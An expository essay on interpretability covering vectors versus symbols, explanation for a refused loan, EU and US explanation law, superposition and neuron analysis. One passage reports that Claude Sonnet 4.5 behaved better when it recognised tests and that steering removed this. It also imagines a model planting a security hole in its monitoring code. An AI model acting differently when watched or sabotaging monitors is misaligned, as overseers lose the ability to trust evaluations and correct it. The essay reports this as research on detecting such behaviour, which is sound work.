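# Translating a neural network's internal numbers into symbols people understand

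## Vectors, symbols and explanations

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. A training procedure uses examples to adjust the network's internal settings until most of its outputs are right, so its builders do not write its rules themselves. People explain decisions in words their listeners already know, as when a doctor tells a patient that she is withholding a drug because the patient is allergic to it. A network's internal numbers come with no such words, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, try to supply them.

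### One decision in a very small network

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. In *Learning Internal Representations* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams drew a network small enough to follow by hand. It outputs yes when exactly one of two switches is on and no otherwise, a task logicians call exclusive or.

The network has two input units, one output unit and one hidden unit between them. Each unit holds a single number. To compute it, the unit multiplies the number from each unit that feeds into it by a weight (the fixed strength of that connection) and adds up the results. If the sum is above the unit's threshold, the unit turns on and holds 1. Otherwise it holds 0. The hidden unit receives each switch with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both switches are on. The output unit also receives each switch with a weight of 1, but it receives the hidden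 unit with a weight of −2, and its threshold is 0.5.

| Switches | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

Units that compute at the same step form a layer, and the vector a layer computes for one input is an activation. (Older papers often use "activation" for the value of a single unit.) Each position in the vector is a dimension, or coordinate. In a hidden layer, each dimension is one neuron. The hidden layer here has one neuron and therefore one dimension.

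The output unit's sum also shows what a direction is. The chapter points out that the hidden unit is just one more input to the output unit, as if the network had received three numbers instead of two. The output unit multiplies those three numbers by 1, 1 and −2 and adds the results. Such a set of weights is a direction, and the sum measures how far a vector extends along it. The sum is 1 for the vector (1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1). The network decides by comparing this sum with 0.5.

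It is easy to see that this hidden unit stands for "both on". Hidden units in trained networks are harder to name. They represent neither the input nor the output, so nobody specifies what they should stand for, even during training, and people have to name them afterwards.

### The same steps in a language model

A language model takes in text and gives a score to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for building large ones. A transformer begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looking up a stored vector for each. That vector is the token's embedding. (The term covers any vector that stands for an item, including a whole text or an image.)

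*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) prints part of the embedding for "airplane" from Word2Vec, a widely used set of word vectors that a network learned by predicting missing words. The embedding's 300 numbers have no labels, but words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Something similar seems to hold in the brain. Silver and Mitchell report that a reader's brain activity for "celery" is closer to that for "tomato" than to that for "airplane", and that such similarities correlate highly with the ones in Word2Vec.

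The embedding then enters what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a running vector that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. If x₀ is the embedding, the first layer computes a function of it and adds the result, giving x₁ = x₀ + f₁(x₀). The second layer gives x₂ = x₁ + f₂(x₁), and so on through the remaining layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers. Each token has its own stream. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's, while the other layers work on each token's vector separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

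The final layer, the unembedding, turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has one direction per token and computes each score by measuring the vector along that direction, as the output unit of the switch network does. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. It can predict the next word only from the present one, so it can learn little more than that one word often follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The rest of what a language model does depends on what its layers add to the stream, so a translator has to examine what the layers add.

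The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Its coordinates have no special status, because the model would behave exactly the same if someone rotated the whole space and every matrix that acts on it to match. For this reason, and because of superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions), researchers look for meaning in directions as well as in single dimensions.

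### What makes a word a symbol

Silver and Mitchell define a symbol broadly, as a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept. They define a concept as an object, a collection of objects or an abstract idea that an agent can learn and represent. A team's mascot is a symbol under this definition, and so is a souvenir that only its owner connects with a particular holiday. The symbols in an explanation must also be discrete, mean something to the people who use them, and combine with one another.

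Symbols are discrete. The word "peach" still names the same fruit when it is written in bad handwriting, and English has no word a third of the way from "peach" to "plum". Between two vectors, however, there is always another vector, and the network can compute with it just as well. A symbol must also mean something to the people who read it. "Neuron 4,071" is discrete, but a reader learns nothing from it about the network's decision until someone finds out what the neuron responds to. Symbols can also be combined, so a person who knows "striped", "horse" and "not" can understand "a horse that is not striped" without having met the phrase before.

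Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, sets a stricter standard, with eight conditions for a symbol system. In short, the system must consist of arbitrary tokens, explicit rules must combine and recombine them purely by their shape, and the whole system must be open to a systematic interpretation. Harnad gives a thermostat as an example that falls short. An observer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the thermostat contains no representation of that rule. Similarly, a sentence may fit everything a network does without corresponding to anything inside it.

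*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways of putting knowledge into a network. The most straightforward is a local representation, which gives each entity its own unit. It is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. A distributed representation, the alternative to one symbol per concept, lacks that correspondence because each concept is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

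Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, built a theory of the mind on this idea. He proposed that intuitive thinking runs on "subsymbols", the activities of individual units that each stand for less than a whole concept. The prevailing view in cognitive science was that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, even when the thinker is unaware of any rule. One of Smolensky's examples is Rumelhart and McClelland's model, which forms the past tense of English verbs. A person describes the task with the words "go" and "went", but the model represents "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which concern how the mouth shapes neighbouring sounds.

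People had taken those features from phonetics, so a specialist could say what each of them was. The hidden units that a network learns in training have no such ready-made descriptions. Smolensky wrote that there was no general answer yet to which patterns correspond to which concepts, and he listed analyzing learned hidden units as one way to find an answer. Much of interpretability research attempts that analysis on networks far larger than any he could have studied.

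Smolensky also made the stronger claim that a complete, formal and precise account of intuitive processing is generally feasible only at the level of the units. He held that a description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or inexact, and that it relates to the full account roughly as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. He made an exception for the conscious following of rules, which concepts can describe fairly precisely. If the same is true of today's networks, then every translation into words leaves something out, which matters if the missing part affected the decision. But Smolensky offered this as a hypothesis about human minds, and said he aimed to formulate it, not to argue for its scientific merit. It does not show how much of any particular network words can capture.

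### Harnad's problem and its reverse

Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols. He compares it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown characters, and the learner never reaches a meaning. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language, since cryptologists have managed something similar with ancient scripts. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language, and he places a machine that has only symbols in that position.

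His proposed solution starts with the senses, which produce analog copies of the shapes that things project onto them. These copies are enough for telling two things apart. Learning then filters them down to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from anything they might be confused with, and a name such as "horse" is attached to the result. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both connected to the senses in this way, "zebra" can be defined as "horse" and "stripes" together, which connects it to the senses too. A person who had never seen a zebra could then recognize one from that description.

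Harnad proposed neural networks as a likely mechanism for learning the features in this scheme. He argued that networks avoid the grounding problem as long as they are not intended to be symbol systems, but that they lack the systematic meaning that comes from combining symbols by rule.

The problem is reversed for a trained network. It can already tell horses from zebras, or complete sentences correctly, using vectors that training has tied to its inputs and outputs, but we lack the words to describe those vectors. Similarly, a native speaker can hear at once that a sentence is wrong without being able to give the rule.

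Harnad's argument might also apply to a language model trained only on text, since he says that someone learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would not learn what the words mean even with the entire body of Chinese literature. This raises the question of whether the model's vectors refer to anything in the world. A translator doesn't need to settle that question to find out which vectors lead to which answers and what a person would call those vectors.

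Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, describe one version of this reversed task. They begin with symbols people already understand and ground them in a combination of raw data, such as images, and the system's own learned representations. They expect the resulting connections to be noisy at best. They also see little reason to expect the abstractions a system forms for itself to match human ones.

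### The words, the activation, the label and the explanation

Suppose a language model receives the words "The animal that looks like a horse in pyjamas is the" and continues with "zebra". The input and output are ordinary symbols that people can read without any special method. If the user asks why and the model replies "because zebras have stripes", that reply is also output, produced through the same unembedding as the first answer. It may or may not describe how the model arrived at "zebra".

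The activation lies between them. At a middle layer, the residual stream holds perhaps 4,000 numbers at the position of the final "the", and the model computes its answer from these and from the vectors at the earlier words. Silver and Mitchell make a similar distinction for people. They distinguish the printed word "peach" from the brain activity it sets off, some of which encodes the letters and some the fruit.

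A researcher then finds a direction along which this activation has a high value. Activations for tigers, barcodes and pedestrian crossings also have high values along it, so the researcher labels the direction "striped". This label appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and it can be wrong. A researcher who had looked only at the barcodes and crossings might have chosen "black and white", which doesn't fit the tigers.

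Unlike a label, an explanation of the decision describes what led to what, in this case that the word "pyjamas" brought in stripes, and that stripes together with "horse" produced "zebra". It therefore predicts that removing the stripes from the activation should change the answer, perhaps to "donkey". An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the model computes, and a correct label does not guarantee that. The activation might measure high along the "striped" direction while the model gets "zebra" another way, for instance because the joke about the pyjamas appeared word for word in its training text.

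## The argument that explanations need symbols

Someone who asks why the model answered "zebra" gets no help from a list of 4,000 numbers, even though the model computed its answer from them. Kambhampati and colleagues build an argument on this point. They conclude that an AI system needs a layer of symbols that it shares with its users, however it computes its decisions. In steps, the argument runs:

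1. An explanation has an audience, and it fails if that audience cannot understand it.
2. It must therefore use terms that the audience already has.
3. The vectors inside a network are not such terms.
4. People and machines could exchange raw signals instead, such as images, videos or recorded movements, but this overloads people.
5. The system therefore needs symbols that its users already understand, and some way of connecting them to its vectors.

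This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on how well it rules out the alternatives. One alternative is for people to learn to read the vectors. Kambhampati and colleagues reject this in a single clause, as a poor way for us to design our own future, which is a value judgement. A practical objection is that whatever a person learned from reading one model might be useless for the next. The coordinates of a residual stream have no special status, so two models could behave identically and have quite different internal numbers. Radiologists learn to read shades of grey that mean nothing to their patients, but an X-ray of a lung looks much the same from one machine to the next.

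The other alternative is raw signals, which Kambhampati and colleagues think place an intolerable load on people. They suggest that this load may be why humans evolved a symbolic language. They report no measurement of it, and they limit the claim to complex tasks that involve a series of decisions and draw partly on knowledge people can state. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to slow down near schools could watch pairs of recorded drives and pick the better one each time until the car's software learns what the good ones have in common. Or they could say "slow down near schools". Both methods can work in principle, but the comparisons are far more cumbersome when the person already knows the rule.

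### A refused loan in three forms

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a loan of €8,000. She earns €2,100 a month, pays €900 a month on other debts and started her present job seven months ago. The lender's network turns her application into an activation of 64 numbers and computes a score of 0.41 from them. The lender refuses her application because it approves only those that score 0.50 or more.

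The lender could send her the vector, which begins (0.82, −1.47, 0.05, 2.31). The network computes the score using only these 64 numbers. But she can't check them for mistakes, because no single number represents her debt or her job, and she can't tell what she would have to change. An expert she hired would also need the network's weights, and would then have to translate the numbers into terms she understands.

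The lender could instead return her application form as a heat map, with each entry shaded by how much it affected the score. Her debt payments are dark red and her time in the job is pale orange, so she checks the debt figure first. If someone typed €900 where she wrote €90, she finds the mistake. But if the figure is right, she doesn't learn whether the lender compared her debts with her income or with a fixed limit, or how far she would have to reduce them.

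Or the lender could write: "We refused the loan because your debt payments take up 43% of your income. If they had been €700 a month or less, we would have approved it." The applicant can then dispute the figure, pay off a debt before applying again, or argue that the limit is unfair to someone whose largest debt ends next month. She can repeat the explanation to a lawyer. She can also ask the lender to rerun her application with payments of €690. If the network still rejects it, the lender's second sentence was false.

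The sentence is also the easiest of the three to fake. The vector is the activation itself, and a program has to compute the heat map from the network, but someone could write the sentence without looking at the network. Using shared symbols therefore makes an explanation usable but doesn't ensure that it is faithful.

### Who is asking, and compared with what

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, often without naming the alternative, which Miller calls the foil. They also expect to hear only one or two of the many causes, and a good explainer chooses these according to what the listener already believes.

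The loan applicant could have several foils in mind. If she wonders why the lender refused her rather than approving her, the answer is that her debt payments exceed €700. If she wonders why it refused her but approved her brother, who earns the same, the answer is that he pays only €300 a month on his debts. If she wonders why it didn't offer her a smaller loan, the answer could be that it doesn't make loans below €8,000, which has nothing to do with the network. Her activation is the same 64 numbers in every case, and they don't show which difference she cares about. So even with a perfect translation of the whole vector, someone would still have to choose the part that answers her question.

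Kambhampati and colleagues describe the listener's side of this with two models: the one that drives the system's decisions, and the person's picture of that model, which she uses to predict what the system will do. She asks for an explanation when the two differ. Our applicant may have expected to get the loan because she believes lenders only care about missed payments and she has never missed one. A successful explanation corrects her picture just enough for the refusal to make sense. It has to use her vocabulary because it has to change her picture. In experiments with game-playing programs, the group answers questions of this kind, in which a user asks why the program didn't follow the plan the user expected.

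Even if Smolensky's hypothesis holds for a lender's network, and concepts can't capture everything it does, the applicant needs only one true statement about the difference between refusal and approval. This is easier to provide than a full description of the network.

### Symbols for talking and symbols for thinking

This argument is separate from the much older claim that a machine must reason in symbols to be intelligent, which Kambhampati and colleagues consider unsettled. In their proposal, the system makes its decisions entirely with its own internal models, which may be neural networks, and uses the symbolic layer only to explain decisions and take advice. They compare symbols to emotions, which may not be essential to intelligence but which a machine must handle to interact with people.

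Neither claim implies the other. A network that reasons without symbols could still come with a good interpreter, and a program that reasons entirely in symbols could be unreadable if it created those symbols for efficiency.

Silver and Mitchell take a position in between. They hold that symbols are mainly tools for communication, and that the underlying patterns of neural activity implement thinking. But they add that people also use symbols to describe, justify and guide their own thoughts, and that having words for things makes it easier to learn about the world. If they are right, a system that learned to explain itself to others might come to use the same symbols in its own reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues also raise this possibility in a footnote, but leave it open.

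The distinction affects how far we should trust an explanation. A system that derives its decision from the rule "refuse if debts exceed a third of income" can print the rule, and the explanation is true by construction. If the system derives the decision from vectors instead, the sentence about debts is an approximation that someone has to check. Kambhampati and colleagues argue only for a layer of symbols on top, which avoids a dispute about the nature of intelligence but leaves them with the problem of making explanations faithful to what the system computes. The first open challenge they list is approximating the explanation in the shared vocabulary.

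### Explanations without words

Heat maps explain a network's answer about an image without words, by marking the pixels that contributed most to it. Mileo (2023), in *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, argues that this isn't enough. If a map marks the area around a dog's paw, the viewer still doesn't know whether the shape of the paw mattered, or its colour, or the ground next to it. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, gives a more extreme example, in which the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a husky looks almost the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

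Explaining a decision with similar examples has the same weakness. A network might support a diagnosis by showing a doctor three earlier scans that it treats as similar to the current one, all of which turned out to show tumours. Any two scans resemble each other in many ways, so the doctor has to guess which resemblance the network used. Someone shown tigers, barcodes and pedestrian crossings has the same problem deciding whether the common feature is "striped" or "black and white".

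I̶n̶

 both cases the viewer has to supply the concept. This seems to me a better objection to wordless explanations than the overload that Kambhampati and colleagues complain of, because it applies even to a single picture that anyone can take in at a glance.

 

Pictures still do some jobs better than words. If a map of a skin photograph highlights the ruler beside the mole, a doctor sees at once that something has gone wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this and want a symbolic layer in addition to images and demonstrations.

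Another difficulty is that people have tacit skills. They can't explain how they ride bicycles or recognize faces, yet nobody distrusts them for that reason. Asking a network to give reasons in words may therefore hold it to a standard that people don't meet. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that people designed many domains, and that in those domains they give advice in explicit terms and expect explanations in the same terms. Lending is one such domain. They add that people invent words even for mostly tacit skills, such as "pick and roll" in basketball.

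The reply works for loans, but many other cases are less clear-cut. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why. On Silver and Mitchell's account, any reason the doctor then gives describes neural activity that doesn't consist of symbols. If so, people's explanations of their own judgments would require the same kind of translation as explanations of a network, and could be wrong in the same way.

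### Doing without the translation

Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque network cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the network and nobody would need the network. For decisions with serious consequences, Rudin says people should use models that are readable from the start. One of Rudin's examples predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used and that may draw on more than 130 factors.

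This is consistent with using shared symbols, since "age" and "prior offences" are shared symbols. Rudin builds the decision from them, so nothing needs translating. That is probably the better choice for our lender, which has only a handful of named inputs. Rudin's approach is harder to apply when the inputs are pixels or free text, because a short list of rules about single pixels would not be readable either. Mileo agrees with Rudin that a model can be readable without being less accurate, but proposes extracting rules and concepts from a trained network and having experts check them.

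Other researchers accept an opaque network without requiring a full translation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large list of directions. It hoped they would lead to a readable version of any activation. The team kept getting better at rebuilding activations, but after six months it couldn't tell whether it was closer to that goal. It learned more by trying the method on tasks with a measurable result, and now recommends judging every tool this way.

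The main example in Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers compared the activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference from the model's activations. This raised the rate to about 8% without requiring the researchers to understand the rest of the model.

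That is good evidence against needing a complete translation, but weaker evidence against needing symbols. The researchers found the direction by writing prompts about being tested, and the finding matters to other people because they can put it in a sentence: the model behaved better when it thought it was in a test. Nanda also describes a case in which the pragmatic approach would need a full explanation. If a company caught a model planting a security hole in its monitoring code, the model might have been confused or might have meant to do it. Somebody would have to make a rigorous case for what happened and why, and the people acting on that case would need it in words.

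### What the law requires

Lawmakers and judges have had to decide what counts as an explanation for the person who receives it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, began much like our example. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the score it showed her even suggested that her credit was very good.

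The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions of this kind. An expert in the Viennese proceedings thought this had to include the mathematical formula and the value the agency had assigned to the customer for each factor. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the system is, the company has to explain in plain language the procedure and principles it actually applied. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result.

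The ruling supports much of the argument for shared symbols. It requires an explanation that the affected person can understand and use to contest the decision, and its suggestion about different data is contrastive in Miller's sense. The explanation must also be faithful, because it has to describe what was "actually applied." A company that considers its method a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

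Article 86 of the EU AI Act also lets people demand clear and meaningful explanations when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. BEUC, the European consumer organization that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

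It is not entirely clear when people can begin to rely on Article 86. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX, outside the postponed part, so it appears to have applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 depends on that classification, so it is doubtful that the right has much practical effect before December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

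In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long given people the right to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender may not just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's sample form is in effect an official vocabulary for refusals. It lists reasons a lender can tick, including "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would fit our applicant. If the true reason is not on the form, ticking the closest one does not comply. The official commentary requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. But lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" can be enough. US law therefore requires lenders to name the true factors, but it requires less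 explanation of how they worked than the European Court does.

A lender can often meet these demands without looking inside its network, by changing one named input at a time and seeing how the score changes. This is much harder when the reason is not one of the inputs. Suppose the lender uses a language model that reads two years of the applicant's bank statements. The inputs are now thousands of tokens, mostly shop names and amounts, and the model's activations may represent something like "her income has become irregular". Because that is not a named input, the lender would have to find it in the activations before giving it as the reason.

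## Why a single dimension rarely has a meaning

A single dimension usually means little on its own. In some layers, training doesn't favor one set of coordinates over another, so the coordinates come out more or less at random. A network may also store more concepts than it has dimensions, and then no choice of coordinates can give every concept its own. Some neurons do have a clear meaning. The lender's task would be easy if one number in its model's activations rose whenever an applicant's income became irregular and stayed near zero for everyone else, because somebody could then label that number "irregular income".

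### Turning every vector at once

The first problem is clearest in word embeddings. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) explains that models such as Word2Vec usually learn two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour of other words. Training adjusts both sets of vectors until the dot products between the two sets fit the text. A dot product multiplies two vectors position by position and adds the results. The coordinates affect the predictions only through these sums.

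The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.14, 0.99), whose dot product is 0.10 + 0.70, again 0.8. All four coordinates have changed, but a model that uses only dot products makes exactly the same predictions. This also holds for 100,000 word vectors with 300 dimensions, as long as they all get the same rotation. If a researcher had labelled the first coordinate "drinks" before the rotation, the label would now be wrong, even though the model's predictions about drinks had not changed.

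Training starts from random numbers, so it can end up at any of these rotations. Zobnin trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings and listed the words with the most extreme values on each dimension. The two models' lists had much less in common before Zobnin rotated both models to a standard set of axes than afterward. We would therefore learn little about dimension 17 of one model from a label for dimension 17 of the other.

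Since turning the vectors costs nothing, one might hope to find a rotation that makes every dimension readable. Zobnin proved that this is impossible on one measure of readability. For dimension k, the measure takes every pair of words i and j, multiplies their values on that dimension, multiplies the result by the dot product of their whole vectors, and adds up the results:

I(k) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

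The measure I(k) is high when similar words have similar values on dimension k. The total for the whole model is the sum of I(k) over all dimensions. For any pair of words, the products wᵢₖwⱼₖ add up to the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ, so the total equals the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all pairs. A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so it can move interpretability between dimensions but can't change the total.

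The two vectors above can serve as a vocabulary of two words:

| | First dimension | Second dimension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before turning | 2.92 | 0.36 | 3.28 |
| After turning by 45 degrees | 0.68 | 2.60 | 3.28 |

The total can still be concentrated in a few dimensions. Zobnin did this with singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the axis with the highest score, then the best axis perpendicular to it, and so on. Several of the first axes in the Russian models were easy to read: one collected surnames, another fairy-tale characters, and another the words that Wikipedia's editors use on discussion pages. The later axes therefore score lower. Zobnin had not yet compared the measure with people's judgments, so the proof is about similar words having similar values, which is only part of what makes an axis readable.

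The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are just as arbitrary, so a researcher who inspects them one by one and finds nothing readable learns very little about whether the stream contains readable concepts.

### More concepts than dimensions

Rotating the space can separate concepts that are mixed across neurons only if there are at least as many neurons as concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two concepts that each have their own neuron. Turning the space by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two directions are still perpendicular, so turning the space back separates them. With three concepts and two neurons, no rotation can give each concept its own neuron, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions.

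*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses colours to illustrate the point. Suppose a network has only two dimensions in which to store how much red, green and blue light falls on a spot. It can give each colour a direction of length 1 and spread the three evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

Green light of strength 2 gives about (−1, 1.73). Both coordinates are nonzero, although only one colour is present. Blue light of strength 2 also gives a first coordinate of −1, so someone who looked only at that coordinate couldn't tell green from blue.

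The network can still recover the colour from the whole vector. Measuring (−1, 1.73) along the three directions gives −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, only green at strength 2 remains, which is correct. Shi and colleagues show that this works at any strength as long as only one of the three colours is present. Red and green light of strength 1 together give (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure gives 0.5 for each, half the true strength. Equal amounts of all three add up to (0, 0), which is also the vector for darkness, so no method of reading the vector could distinguish white light from darkness.

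Whether sharing a dimension helps the network depends on how often the concepts occur together. Shi and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which two concepts share a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. Suppose each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. If the network stored only the first and always treated the second as absent, its average squared error would be 0.01. If it stores both, it makes errors only when they occur together, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. It then misses both, so the average squared error is 0.0002, fifty times smaller. If each concept were present in more than half of all inputs, sharing would be worse than storing only one.

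The theory that networks do this, and that this makes their neurons hard to read, comes mainly from Elhage, Hume and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), although others had speculated about it before. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Training produced these arrangements because they reduced the error.

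Large networks have much more room. A space with n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The three colours in our plane overlap by 0.5, ignoring the sign, and no other arrangement of three directions has a smaller worst overlap. With 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, the worst overlap must be at least about 0.015. At an overlap that small, an active concept would look like a very faint trace of many others, and the network can filter out most of these traces.

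This would explain why researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) used a program to generate the pictures that most excite particular neurons in an image network. For one neuron, the result was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, which have no obvious concept in common. If the network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features, and those features need not be related. In the lender's model, the neuron that responds to irregular income might also respond to Portuguese recipes.

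A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, because a neuron can also respond to several features when their directions don't line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from their toy models to real networks. One difficulty is that researchers choose the features in a toy model, while in a real network the claim that there are more features than dimensions depends on what counts as one feature. Elhage and colleagues suggested counting any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

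### Layers in which single neurons matter

The argument from rotation fails wherever a network applies a function to each coordinate separately. The ReLU, a common function of this kind, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns (0.8, −0.6) into (0.8, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives about (0.99, 0.14), which the ReLU doesn't change because neither number is negative. Rotating it back then gives (0.8, −0.6) instead of (0.8, 0). The rotated network would compute something different, so the choice of coordinates matters here.

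Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. The layers of most image networks have one, as do a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, but word embeddings and the residual stream do not. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because superposition has the opposite effect. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether they do.

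An early experiment suggested that a single neuron is no more meaningful than any other direction in the space of a network's activations. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the images that most excited a single neuron with the images that measured highest along a random direction in that space. It tested a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, a well-known network that classifies photographs. The top images for one neuron in the digit network shared a round stroke at the bottom, but the top images for random directions had just as much in common. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

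They had judged this by looking at small sets of pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the looking with a score. They assembled a large collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears, from colours and materials to lamps and cats' legs. For each neuron, their program does the following:

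1. It records the neuron's value at every position in every image.
2. It keeps only the positions where the value is in the neuron's top 0.5%.
3. For each concept, it divides the area that the neuron and the concept share by the area that either of them covers.
4. If the result exceeds 0.04, it counts the neuron as a detector for that concept.

The threshold is lenient. If a neuron's top positions cover 100,000 pixels and lamps cover 100,000, a shared area of about 7,700 pixels is enough for the neuron to count as a lamp detector. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks rank against one another. They also asked people to check the labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the program's labels for neurons that had a recognizable meaning, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written.

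They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of that layer and counted again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. With smaller rotations, the count fell steadily as the rotation increased. The rotated layer contained the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation and the network would then classify every image as before. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both of the networks it tested.

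This seems to me the better evidence for image networks. A network gives similar images similar vectors, so the few images that measure highest along almost any direction will tend to look alike. To count as a detector, a neuron has to match the area that a concept covers across the whole collection, and few random directions do that. But the experiment doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning. When a neuron passed the threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match, so they would have recorded a neuron for dogs and bathtubs as a detector for just one of them. The method also misses any concept that is not in the collection.

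### Neurons in language models

Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons with a clear meaning were especially rare in large language models, and many researchers switched from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which learn their own list of directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that this switch was premature. They asked how many neurons it takes to explain a given behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta.

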